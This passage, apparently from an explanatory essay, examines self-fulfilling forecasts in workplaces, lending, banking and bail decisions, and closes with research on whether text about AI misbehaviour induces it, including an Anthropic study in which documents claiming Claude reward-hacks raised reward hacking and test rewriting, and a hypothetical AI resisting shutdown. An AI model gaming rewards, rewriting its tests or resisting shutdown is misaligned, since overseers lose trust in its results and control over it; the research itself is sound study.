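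In a telephone survey after their contracts ended, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tills or breaks. Biased managers were less likely to give them cleaning duties, the least popular task. A manager has to talk to a cashier to send them off to clean or to ask them to stay late. Glover and colleagues therefore think that biased managers simply had less to do with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Cashiers scanned about 1.5 more items a minute under managers they later remembered, and minority cashiers were less likely to remember the biased ones.

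The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that performance fell. The difference in how many managers the cashiers remembered was only 1.5 percentage points and was significant at just the 10% level. Half of the cashiers did not answer the survey, and people may remember the managers they worked well for. The survey also could not rule out that biased managers made minority cashiers doubt themselves without the cashiers noticing.

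The causation could also run the other way. Managers took the test about 17 months after the period studied, so earlier bad experiences with minority cashiers could have affected their scores. Glover and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because most of the managers had been in their stores for over ten years and had supervised many other people.

Across all shifts, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well. But on the roughly one in nine days they spent mostly with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than their colleagues. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain set a higher standard for minority applicants because biased managers would later reduce their output. The managers' low expectations therefore brought minority cashiers' performance down to about the same level as their colleagues', and the chain would not have seen the problem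 in its average figures.

If reduced contact explains the harm, hiding a low opinion of an employee would not be enough to prevent it. The manager would also have to spend as much time with that employee as with the others.

### Monitoring that provokes cheating and monitoring that prevents it

Suspicion can also make managers watch employees more closely. David Packard, who co-founded the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP), worked in the late 1930s for General Electric, which guarded its tool and parts bins against theft. In a passage of his memoir quoted in IZA World of Labor's *Fairness and motivation*, he recalled that many employees tried to prove the suspicion justified by taking tools and parts whenever they could. At HP, he left the storerooms open. This is one executive's memory, and General Electric may have guarded the bins because staff were already stealing.

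Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of agency*, looked for this reaction more systematically. They surveyed about 100 employees in the United States, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees reported taking more unapproved breaks, stealing more equipment and working slowly on purpose more often. That could be because employers monitor workplaces where people already break the rules, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be monitored electronically. Jean (2022) reports in *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* that the employees who were told they would be monitored were more likely to cheat.

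*Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) quotes the researchers' explanation that monitored employees "subconsciously feel that they are less responsible for their own conduct". They leave it to the person watching to prevent cheating. This differs from guilt aversion because employees need not think that anyone expects them to cheat. Thiel also told Jean that monitored employees conclude their employer doesn't trust or value them and see no reason to do good work. An employer could respond to that second reaction by explaining that the monitoring applies to everyone, but this would not restore employees' sense of responsibility.

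The experiment probably understates deterrence. The participants were doing tasks for a study, so being caught presumably put nobody's job at risk.

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied call-centre employees doing their ordinary jobs and got a different result. The employees phoned people to ask for donations to charities. They earned more if more people agreed to give, which tempted them to record pledges that nobody had made. The company checked for this by calling back some of the supposed donors.

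The company checked calls to detect false pledges, and for the experiment it varied the share of these that it reported to the call centres. It kept checking enough calls to measure how much employees cheated. When it reported fewer false pledges, employees had reason to think it was checking less. Neither they nor their supervisors knew about the experiment, so their behaviour was not a response to being studied.

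Many employees recorded more false pledges when the company seemed to be checking less, as the deterrence mechanism predicts. This counts against the idea that people generally respond to lighter supervision by being more honest. But a substantial share of employees did not change their behaviour. Those who took advantage tended to think the company treated its staff unfairly. Reducing checks is therefore riskiest where staff already resent their employer, which may also be where a new check would cause the most offence.

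The results of these two experiments are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Thiel and colleagues told people that they would be watched, in a setting where being caught probably mattered little. Nagin and colleagues changed the apparent chance of being caught, in a job where employees already knew about the checks and nobody announced anything new. Announcing surveillance can therefore do harm even if a higher risk of detection does good. An employer who suspects some of the staff might do better to run routine checks on everybody more often than to introduce surveillance aimed at the suspects, though neither study tested that choice directly.

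How employers explain monitoring also seems to matter. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined earlier studies and found that employees had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. Thiel recommends telling employees exactly what the employer will monitor and who will see the data, and not using the data to punish people. The last suggestion would remove much of the deterrence that Nagin and colleagues observed.

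Employers may be unable to undo the effect of a new control by removing it. IZA World of Labor describes an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness nearly doubled and did not fall when the centres dropped the fines. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about being late until the fine made lateness something they could buy.

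### Scores for likely leavers and insider threats

Packard's company later began scoring its staff on how likely they were to quit. INFORMS's *Predictive Analytics* (2013) describes how two HP analysts built a model from two years of records on pay, performance ratings, job changes and resignations. The model gave each of more than 330,000 employees a "Flight Risk" score. Only a few senior managers saw the scores, and most employees did not know about them. The project's leader said HP used them to make adjustments that would encourage people to stay, not to penalise anyone.

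HP credited the scores with helping to reduce turnover in a team of about 300 people, from 20% in some regions to 15%. If the scores caused the fall, they were self-defeating forecasts, as an employer would want. But the account describes no similar team that didn't use the scores, so the fall could have had another cause, such as fewer vacancies at other companies.

The 40% of employees with the highest scores included 75% of those who would quit. If 15% of all staff quit in a year, about 28% of the high-scoring group would leave, compared with about 6% of everyone else. The score is informative, but 72% of the high-scoring group would stay. Offering the whole group a conversation about their careers would do little harm, but taking important work away from them would mostly penalise people who had no plans to leave.

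Other companies tell line managers which individuals are at risk of quitting. Experts interviewed for SHRM's *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks* thought this was a bad idea. One of them usually reports results only for groups of at least 15 people. Helen Poitevin, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told SHRM that a manager "can never un-know" that an employee has a high score. George LaRocque, another analyst, warned that a badly handled conversation about the risk could drive out somebody who would have stayed.

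Employers may also use the scores against staff. HR Brew's *Employee turnover is expensive* (2023) reports that workers' advocates fear companies will choose whom to lay off based on who seems likely to leave. By contrast, industry analysts writing for UNLEASH (2026) describe managers who receive long lists of likely leavers with little guidance, respond inconsistently and eventually do nothing.

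None of these accounts includes a trial of how acting on a score affects resignations. HP's figures compare one team before and after, and the rest is practitioners' opinion. An employer could measure the effect by ignoring the scores of some randomly chosen employees and comparing their resignation rate with that of the others.

Insider-threat software scores staff for the risk that they will steal data or sabotage systems. It typically compares a person's logins, downloads and messages with their own past behaviour and their colleagues' behaviour. Its alerts usually go to a security team, which may watch the employee secretly, restrict their access or open an investigation. An employee who suddenly can't open their usual files will probably guess that they are under suspicion.

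In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore and colleagues (2016) warned that organisations can make the threat worse by relying too heavily on surveillance and punishment. They reported that incidents were less common where staff felt supported by the organisation, but this correlation could also arise because an organisation may well become less supportive after a theft. Like the accounts of flight-risk scores, this evidence doesn't come from a trial of acting on such scores, so it can't show whether investigating someone under suspicion makes them more or less likely to do harm.

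### A loan with two correct forecasts

Lenders often respond to suspicion by charging more. Suppose someone wants to borrow 100 for a year. Assume that safe investments pay no interest, lenders recover nothing after a default, and competition forces lenders to break even on average. If lenders forecast default with probability *p*, they must ask for 100/(1 − *p*) in repayment.

The borrower's income at the end of the year will be 0 with probability 0.05, 108 with probability 0.35, or 200 with probability 0.60. The borrower repays whenever this income is high enough.

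| Forecast of default | Repayment required | Incomes too low to repay | Actual risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105.3 | 0 | 5% |
| 7% | 107.5 | 0 | 5% |
| 10% | 111.1 | 0 and 108 | 40% |
| 40% | 166.7 | 0 and 108 | 40% |

The forecasts of 5% and 40% are both self-consistent. The borrower has the same prospects in each case, and the lenders' records would confirm whichever forecast they had used. The risk jumps when the required repayment passes 108, which happens at a forecast of about 7.4%. Lenders who start at 7% will find they were slightly too pessimistic and move down to 5%, while those who start at 10% will find they were much too optimistic and move up to 40%.

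Lenders gain nothing from the higher default forecast, since they get back 100 on average in both cases. If the costs of default use up whatever income the borrower had, the borrower has 57.8 left on average after repayment with the 5% forecast, but only 20 with the 40% forecast.

A single lender who understood this could escape the worse outcome by asking for 107, which would reduce the risk of default to 5% and bring back 0.95 × 107 = 101.65 on average. But the lender would have to know that the borrower might earn 108, and couldn't learn that from records of loans with a repayment of 166.7, which show only that 40% of those loans fail.

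High rates and the defaults they cause are harder to escape when many lenders each provide a small part of the loan. Suppose that 100 lenders contribute 1 each, and 99 of them ask for 1.667 back. If the last asks for only 1.053, the borrower still owes about 166 in total and still defaults 40% of the time. That lender gets back about 0.63 on average for the 1 they lent. So even lenders who know that lower rates would prevent defaults have no reason to lower their own.

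### Governments, banks and credit ratings

*Servicing the Public Debt* (Calvo, 1988) models a government that borrows from many investors and can refuse to repay part of its debt. Refusing is costly, but so are the taxes needed to repay. If investors expect full repayment, they accept low interest, and the government is better off repaying in full. If they expect it to repay only part, they demand higher interest to make up for the loss. Full repayment would then require more damaging taxes, so the government does repay only part.

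The government in Calvo's model is more like a defector than the borrower in the loan example is, because it could repay its debt but chooses not to. Investors' pessimism changes whether repaying or defaulting is cheaper.

The borrower in the loan example could try to avoid the worse outcome by refusing to promise more than 108, which would rule out a repayment of 166.7. But lenders who still saw a 40% risk of default would expect to get back at most 64.8 on average, so they would not lend. The limit works only if it leads each lender to expect the others to accept it too.

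Creditors can also respond to suspicion by withdrawing their money. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) formally models runs like the one on Merton's bank. In the model, depositors can withdraw whenever they like, but the bank invests in projects that pay well only if the money stays invested. This helps people who don't know when they will need their savings, but it also makes the bank vulnerable to runs.

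Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people deposit 1 each. The bank's investments are worth 1.5 per unit if it waits and only 1 if it sells early, and it promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 20 people who need their money withdraw, the bank pays them 22 in total and keeps the other 78 invested. That 78 grows to 117, so the 80 people who waited get about 1.46 each. But if everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out after paying 90 of them in full. Waiting is better only if no more than about 72 people withdraw, so a depositor who expects a larger run should join it.

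Deposit insurance solves this problem by making it safe for depositors to leave their money in the bank whatever others do. If they trust the insurance, they don't run, and the insurer may never have to pay. An employer or a bank worried about one person's defection rarely has such a cheap remedy, because that person may have reasons to defect that don't depend on fear of what others will do.

Credit ratings can coordinate lenders' expectations. In *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, Manso (2013) modelled firms that must pay more interest when their rating falls. A low rating then makes default more likely, so more than one rating can be accurate. In the loan example, an agency could publish a default risk of either 5% or 40% and be right. Manso argues that agencies should also consider how their ratings affect a firm's chance of survival.

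Manso found that a small change in a firm's prospects can cause a large downgrade or even immediate default, although the rating agency has made no mistake. In the loan example, if the borrower's middle income falls from 108 to 105, it no longer covers the repayment of 105.3. The 5% forecast then stops being self-consistent, leaving only the 40% forecast. An outsider who saw the risk jump after such a small loss of income might conclude that the agency had panicked or had been hiding the problem.

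In Manso's model, more competition between rating agencies can also lead to lower ratings and more defaults. So competition doesn't reliably stop forecasts from harming the people they are about, even if it makes lenders better informed in other ways.

### Does higher interest cause default?

In these models, two forecasts can both be correct, but whether that is true for real borrowers depends on how strongly the terms of a loan affect default. Comparing default rates at high and low interest rates can't isolate this effect, because lenders charge more to people they already consider risky, and high rates may also attract borrowers who don't expect to repay.

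*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) separated these explanations in an experiment with a South African lender. The lender sent about 58,000 letters offering loans at randomly chosen interest rates. More than 4,000 people accepted, and some then learned that they would pay a lower rate than the letter offered. If two groups accepted the same offer but one got a lower rate, any difference in repayment between them must come from the rate itself, not from the kind of person who accepts an expensive loan.

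The lower rate alone made little clear difference to defaults. The lender also told some borrowers, again chosen at random, that they could have cheap loans later if they repaid this one, and they defaulted less. Having a relationship with the lender to lose therefore seems to have mattered more to these borrowers than the interest rate on the current loan.

*The Perils of Bank Lending and Financial Inclusion* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) also found that interest rates had a small effect on defaults. A Mexican bank randomly assigned its credit-card customers annual rates between 15% and 45%. Reducing the rate by 30 percentage points lowered defaults by only about 2.5 percentage points over 26 months.

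That response is far too weak for a pessimistic forecast to confirm itself. Suppose a bank makes one-year loans and recovers nothing on default. If it raises its rate from 15% to 45%, it will collect about as much as before even if it loses 21% of the loans that would otherwise have been repaid, since 145 × 0.79 is about 115. If the higher rate causes only two or three extra defaults per hundred loans, the bank will find that its forecast was much too pessimistic. But it will also collect a lot of extra interest, so it may be slow to correct the mistake.

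Other borrowers react more strongly. *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress* (Dobbie and Song, 2020) analyzes an experiment with Americans who were struggling with credit-card debt. Some received larger interest reductions, which would shorten their repayment plans by removing payments due three to five years later. Others received larger cuts in their immediate monthly payments. The interest reductions improved borrowers' finances despite the delayed benefit, while the lower monthly payments had no positive effect.

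The result suggests that people in serious difficulty are more willing to keep paying when they owe less overall. If a shortage of cash had been the main problem, the immediate help should have worked better. A higher rate could therefore make these people default long before they became unable to afford the next payment.

For mortgages, however, monthly payments do seem to matter. Fuster and Willen (2017), in *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, followed American homeowners whose interest rates were fixed for some years and then adjusted to market rates. After the financial crisis, many of these adjustments greatly reduced payments, whether or not the borrower was in trouble or had asked for help. Fuster and Willen estimated that halving the payment reduced the rate at which homeowners fell behind by more than half.

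A mortgage usually takes a much larger share of income than a credit card, which may be why the effect was so much bigger. Mortgages also most resemble the loan example, where the interest rate makes no difference until the repayment exceeds what the borrower has. A lender can therefore charge a borrower it suspects will default somewhat more for a small loan without causing many defaults, but the same increase on a loan that takes most of the borrower's spare income could cause the default it was meant to cover.

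## Testing whether a forecast was right or made itself right

The effect of suspicion varies with the loan, the job and how the predictor acts on it, so a bank or an employer can't rely on other people's experiments to learn how its own forecasts affect people. Comparing those forecasts with what happened isn't enough either, because a forecast can look accurate by causing the defections it predicted.

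### 200 flagged employees

Suppose software gives each of 200 employees a 50% chance of leaving within a year. The company acts on 150 of these forecasts, for example by moving the employees off important projects, and 75 of those employees leave. This matches the forecast, so the software looks accurate.

The company chose the other 50 flagged employees at random and treated them as if the software had never flagged them. Only 10 of them, or 20%, left. Because the choice was random, about 20% of the 150 would probably also have left if the company had done nothing. That is 30 people, so acting on the forecast caused about 45 of the 75 departures.

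The 50 employees are a hold-out group, which means they are randomly chosen agents whose behavior the predictor forecasts without acting on the forecast. Without them, the company would have known only that 75 out of 150 left, which is consistent with very different situations.

| Departures among the 50 left alone | Risk without action | Effect of acting on the other 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | Caused about 45 departures |
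| 25 | 50% | Made no difference |
| 40 | 80% | Prevented about 45 departures |

The figure of 45 is a net effect. If some employees stayed because they were glad to lose a stressful project, the company drove out more than 45 others. The company also can't tell from this figure which of the 75 would otherwise have stayed.

Groups of this size leave a wide margin of error. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.5 × 0.5/150 + 0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 7 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. Acting therefore raised the risk by 30 points, give or take 14, and caused between 25 and 65 departures. The company can be fairly sure that it did harm, but not how much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100 people in each group.

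### Accurate models that do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that medical prediction has the same problem. In its invented example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of the side effects, so it treats only those a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it was helping. Those patients now die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model appears to distinguish the two groups better than before.

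The proof concerns a common measure of how well a model ranks people. For a model that predicts survival, this measure is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The proof assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the feature the model uses (such as fast or slow growth) each have two possible values. Before doctors use the model, they treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so treatment changes for one group and stays the same for the other. The mix of patients doesn't change, and the outcome isn't certain in either group. Under these conditions, some models harm patients while ranking them at least as well as before. A model can do this even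 if it was highly accurate on the hospital's old records.

The result also applies to defection if departure replaces death. Suppose a company used to treat all of its 1,000 employees alike. Each year, 20% of the 200 with long commutes left, compared with 5% of the other 800. New software flags the 200, and the company takes all of them off important projects. Their departure rate rises to 50%, while the rate for the other 800 stays at 5%. Because the flagged group was already more likely to leave, the gap between the groups widens and the software's ranking score rises from 0.66 to 0.80. Total departures rise from 80 to 140, yet anyone who judged the software by its score would recommend using it more widely.

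If the company had instead given the 200 employees a pay rise that cut their departure rate to 5%, total departures would have fallen from 80 to 50. But the score would have fallen to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the company might have scrapped the software as inaccurate.

The researchers also proved that, under similar conditions, a model whose probabilities match the actual rates both before and after people start using it can't have changed any group's outcomes. Either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment made no difference. The company's forecast of 20% for the long commuters was correct at first and much too low afterwards. A sudden error soon after a model is introduced is therefore a warning that acting on the forecasts may be changing behaviour, although a change in the job market could also cause it. Retraining would raise the forecast to 50%, which would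 be self-consistent, and so remove the warning. The company should therefore find out why the forecast failed before it retrains the model.

Few real companies treated everyone alike before they bought software, because managers already acted on their own suspicions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues left uneven prior treatment to future work, so a rising score doesn't prove harm in an ordinary company. But even without extreme treatment effects, their simulations produced harmful models whose scores improved, sometimes by more than 0.1. Fybish and Susnjak report that researchers have observed harmful self-fulfilling predictions in decisions about resuscitation.

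### People who never get the chance

Excluding an agent leaves the forecast untested, and many people can be wrongly excluded. If a bank rejects 100 loan applicants because it forecasts that 40% would default, 60 of them would have repaid even if the forecast is correct, and 90 would have repaid if the true default rate is 10%.

A bank's records show which of the borrowers it trusted defaulted, but not which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A bank that learns only from these records has a reason to become stricter and none to relax.

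In *Humble Machines* (2022), Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues discuss this second kind of error, treating trustworthy people as untrustworthy. They argue that the public has good reason to distrust AI systems that may make this error, and that those with power over such decisions have a moral duty to care about the harm. A designer should weigh this harm against the harm of trusting the wrong people, including when setting a decision threshold.

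A bank can find out how many trustworthy people it rejects only by lending to some of the applicants it would normally reject. If it forecast that 40% of these applicants would default, but lent to 50 of them chosen at random and only 5 defaulted, it would learn that its forecast was far too high.

### Random hold-out groups

Holding out a random group is the strongest test because the groups differ only by chance at the start, even in ways nobody has measured. In Hewlett-Packard's before-and-after comparison, other differences between the two periods could have affected the result.

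In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher report a large trial of this kind at a South American phone company that wanted to keep its customers by moving them to cheaper plans for their level of use. The company phoned 54,089 customers to recommend a better plan and offer extra credit, and did not call 10,058 others, chosen at random. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers it called left, compared with 6.4% of those it didn't call, so the calls caused about 1,900 customers to leave. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the calls prompted people to reconsider a plan they had kept out of habit, and drew attention to how much they had been overspending.

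The company chose these customers for their spending and how long they had been with it, not because it expected them to leave, so the trial tested a common response to such forecasts rather than a forecast itself. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecommunications company did start with customers it thought likely to leave, and randomly chose some to call. Putting a customer on the call list reduced the chance of leaving from 17.2% to 15.3%. Two similar-looking attempts to keep customers had opposite effects, so a company that hasn't run a trial can't safely assume that its own helps.

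A hold-out group can fail if people find out who is in it. A manager who sees an employee's high score may become distant even after agreeing to take no action, so the company should hide the scores of everyone in the group. Employees in the group may also react to how the company treats others, such as by looking for another job after seeing three colleagues lose their projects. This would raise departures in the hold-out group and make the harm from acting on the scores look smaller than it is.

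One solution is to randomise managers instead of employees. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the equivalent for hospitals: give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers, then compare the average outcomes of all their patients with those of the other caregivers' patients. This tests the overall effect of having the model, including any informal reactions to it. The drawback is that employees with the same manager tend to behave alike, so 200 employees under 20 managers provide less information than 200 randomised individually.

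### Chance differences between decision-makers

Sometimes agents have already been assigned to judges by chance. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used this to study bail hearings in about 421,000 cases in Philadelphia and Miami. At these hearings, a judge decides within a few minutes whether a defendant can go free before trial and on what conditions, based largely on the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Judges worked in rotation, so whether a defendant faced a strict or a lenient one depended mostly on when the hearing took place.

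Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict judge detains 50% of defendants and a lenient one detains 40%. Later, 11% of the strict judge's defendants miss court, compared with 12.5% of the lenient judge's. If the defendants were otherwise alike, the 1.5-point difference must come from the 10% whose detention depended on which judge they got. Detention therefore reduced those people's risk of missing court by 1.5/10, or 15 percentage points.

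This calculation requires three things to be true:

- The judges must differ in how often they detain people.
- The judge must affect later outcomes only through detention.
- Anyone whom the strict judge releases must be someone the lenient judge would also release.

The first was easy to confirm. The second cannot be fully tested, but it is plausible here because bail judges decided only bail, and trial judges were assigned separately. The researchers also found no sign that strict and lenient judges saw different kinds of defendant. Another researcher who studied Philadelphia's bail judges argued that the third fails there, but Dobbie and colleagues found no systematic evidence that it does.

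The table shows the differences between detained and released defendants, in percentage points, and how much of each difference was due to detention. Defendants count as detained if they were still in jail three days after the hearing. The figures for missed court appearances cover only Philadelphia.

| Outcome | Simple comparison | Estimated effect of detention | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
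| Missed a court appearance | −6.3 | −15.6 | ±9.0 |
| New arrest before the case ended | −5.1 | −18.9 | ±8.2 |
| New arrest after the case ended | +7.5 | +12.1 | ±10.8 |
| Any new arrest within two years | +5.0 | −1.5 | ±12.3 |
| In formal employment three to four years later | −10.4 | −9.4 | ±11.2 |

Forecasts that defendants would miss court were self-defeating when they led to detention, presumably because people in jail can't run away. Detention also prevented new arrests while the case was open but led to more afterwards. Over two years these effects roughly cancelled out, so someone looking only at the total could have concluded that detention had no effect on crime. Whether a forecast of crime is self-defeating or self-fulfilling therefore depends on the period it covers.

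Detained defendants were 5 percentage points more likely than released defendants to be arrested again within two years. This simple comparison would have misled a judge who used it to check past decisions, because it seems to confirm that the judges had detained the right people or that jail had made them worse. The estimated effect of detention on rearrest is close to zero, although the margin of error includes a substantial effect in either direction.

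The loss of employment is probably due to convictions, which make it harder to find a job. Detention made defendants 14 percentage points more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. But the employment estimate is compatible with no effect. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, calculated from the same research that three days in jail cost a defendant an average of $29,000 over a working life, and warned that the underlying estimates were noisy.

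These results apply only to the roughly 13% of defendants whose release depended on which judge they got. These defendants were more likely than average to face minor, nonviolent charges. Every judge would have detained another 36%, and the study can't show what those people would have done if released.

An employer could compare managers who act readily on flight-risk scores with managers who don't, if employees are assigned to managers at random. But a manager who is quick to take projects away from employees with high scores may also be worse at running a team, and the employer would then mistake the effects of poor management for effects of the scores.

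### Just above and just below a threshold

An organisation that acts only above a threshold can compare the people just below it with those just above it. Suppose again that a company monitors employees whose forecast probability of leaving is 30% or more. Of the employees with forecasts of 28% or 29%, 21% leave, compared with 38% of those with forecasts of 30% or 31%. The two groups are almost identical except that one is monitored, so the monitoring probably caused most of the 17-point gap.

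The method, known as regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else changes at 30%. It fails if managers can persuade somebody to lower a favourite's score from 31% to 29%, because the people on either side of the threshold will then differ in more than their scores. Companies also need a lot of data, since the method compares only employees close to the threshold.

Even when this test works, its result applies only near the threshold. An employee with a forecast of 80% may already be determined to leave, so monitoring might make no difference. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) notes that extending the result to such people requires further assumptions, for example that the forecast adds the same amount to everyone's risk.

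### Recovering the effect from old records

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also studied whether the effect of a predictor's forecasts can be estimated from existing records, without a threshold or a trial. Their method trains a second model to predict the outcome from a person's characteristics and the forecast they received. In principle, this model can estimate what would happen if the same person received a different forecast.

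It is usually impossible to tell from past records whether a forecast was right or made itself right, because the model always gives identical people identical forecasts. If a bank's forecast of default depends only on debt, heavily indebted borrowers always get high forecasts and expensive loans. When they default, the bank can't tell from its records whether the debt or the expensive loan was responsible, and more data of the same kind won't help.

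The researchers proved that the forecast's effect can be recovered under any of three conditions. In each case, something has to separate the forecast from the characteristics it was based on.

- **The forecasts contain some randomness.** Some systems add random noise to protect privacy, so similar people get different forecasts.
- **The forecasting model is more complex than the real relationship between the characteristics and the outcome.** The extra complexity leaves a pattern in the outcomes that only the forecasts could have caused.
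- **The forecasts fall into separate categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk".** The forecast then jumps at a point where the person's characteristics change only slightly.

The second and third conditions also require the effects of the characteristics and the forecast to add together, with neither effect changing the strength of the other.

The second condition is the least intuitive. Suppose *x* measures a borrower's debt on a scale from 0 to 1, the bank forecasts a default risk of 0.1*x* + 0.2*x*², and the actual risk is 0.15*x* + 0.1*x*². If debt itself has a straight-line effect on default, the *x*² part of the actual risk must come from the forecast. Since 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the default rate by 5. But the same records could also arise if debt itself had a curved effect and the forecast had none. The estimate therefore depends on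 assuming that debt has a straight-line effect, which the bank can't check with these data.

The researchers tested the method on census data to which they added simulated effects of prediction. When one of the conditions held, the second model correctly predicted what would happen under a new forecasting model, and even a little randomness was enough. When none held, including the forecasts made its predictions worse. The tests show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but they don't show how often those assumptions are true of real borrowers. The researchers recommend using the method to guide small changes to a model rather than to justify a very different one.

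They doubt that regulated lenders could assign interest rates at random to get better data. But the South African and Mexican lenders in the previous section did so, and a bank that can do the same has little reason to rely on the shape of a curve.

### When a hold-out group is too dangerous or unfair

Using a hold-out group means accepting that some people in it may defect when the predictor could have stopped them. This is often acceptable. For example, if acting on a forecast would have reduced each employee's risk of leaving by 10 percentage points, leaving 50 of them alone would lead to about five extra resignations. It is not acceptable if a single defection could kill someone or expose thousands of people's medical records, because the victims never agreed to take part.

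A small trial would also reveal little about such rare events. If 1% of flagged people would do serious harm, a hold-out group of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them, so a year without incidents would hardly show that the forecasts were wrong.

Whether a hold-out group is unfair depends on what its members miss. A bank that already knows payment breaks prevent defaults shouldn't withhold them just to measure the effect more precisely. But if the action is a burden, such as taking someone off a project, the hold-out group is better off, and the people the company acts on are the ones with reason to complain. The fairness objection then applies to acting on an untested forecast at least as much as to testing it.

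If a predictor can't leave any of the people it suspects alone, it can protect against all of them and randomise something else. A security team could restrict every suspected employee's access to sensitive files, then randomly choose which of them also get an explanation and a chance to respond. This would show whether the explanation and chance to respond help, but not what effect the restriction has. A predictor could also limit the hold-out group to borderline cases, where it is unsure whether to act. If it has several branches, it could introduce a new system to them in random order and compare the branches that have the system with those that don't have it yet.

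Researchers can compare decision-makers, or people on either side of a threshold, without withholding protection from anyone who would otherwise get it, but they need records of each forecast, what the predictor did about it and what happened next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that datasets rarely include the forecasts. If a security team has investigated everybody it ever suspected, even complete records can't show what any of those people would have done without an investigation.

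## Whether writing about AI misbehaviour makes AI models misbehave

AI developers can test the effect of a forecast more directly than employers can. They can train several copies of a model on texts containing different predictions about AI, then compare how the copies behave in identical situations.

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes online as TurnTrout (2025), argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that forecasts of AI defection in pretraining text may help bring about what they predict, a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment. He wrote that training a powerful model to predict a blog post which says that powerful models will probably have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner has also called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical", in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science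 fiction could be a problem*.

The proposed mechanism is that a model learns from stories and news reports how AI systems tend to behave, and later draws on this when it acts as an AI assistant. If the assistant meets a situation that post-training didn't cover, such as an email saying that somebody is about to shut it down, the model may continue the way stories about AI usually do. Even without an example of the exact behaviour, a general statement that AI systems resist shutdown could be enough, if the model applies the statement to itself.

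A related hypothesis is that text about well-behaved AI makes models behave better. Evidence for this doesn't show that text about AI misbehaviour makes them behave worse, and experiments have produced different results for the two hypotheses.

### Invented documents about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested a narrow version of the idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that goes against what the user wanted. In one of their tasks, a user asks for a persuasive review of a phone based on its specifications. They count it as reward hacking if the model exaggerates the phone's features or plays down reported faults.

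The researchers used a language model to write two large sets of documents. In one set, Anthropic's model Claude often games its rewards, which is called reward hacking, and in the other it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, and both sets use words related to it about equally often. A difference between models trained on the two sets should therefore come from the documents' claims about Claude.

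| Model | Reward hacking with no added documents | After documents saying Claude never does it | After documents saying Claude often does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest model in an internal series** | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| **Claude Haiku** | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The rate nearly doubled in response to claims that Claude cheats, and fell by more than a quarter in response to claims that it doesn't. One of the other models in the series showed no increase, and the researchers didn't know why.

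They then gave the Haiku models several kinds of realistic post-training. All of them removed the increase in the most blatant cheating, in which a model rewrites the test that grades its program so that it always passes. Such attempts had been rare, at 0.09% of cases. One kind of post-training left a rise in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1% to 1.5%. Milder reward hacking remained slightly more common after every kind of post-training, although some of those differences may be due to chance.

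A further experiment suggests that post-training can hide a document's effect without removing it. The researchers took models that rarely pursued rewards after post-training and trained them on a simple task that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, but those that had earlier trained on the documents about a cheating Claude went on to pursue rewards much more often. The documents seem to have influenced what the models learned from this task.

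Hu and colleagues called their results preliminary and noted that they used an unusually large amount of text. Their documents also named Claude and came after the rest of pretraining, whereas most writing about AI misbehaviour names no current model and is scattered among trillions of other words.

### Training with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to real conditions by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage that developers call midtraining. The researchers used four mixtures of text:

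- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed nearly all discussion of AI, as well as text about other hostile non-human minds. This took out about 9% of the web text.
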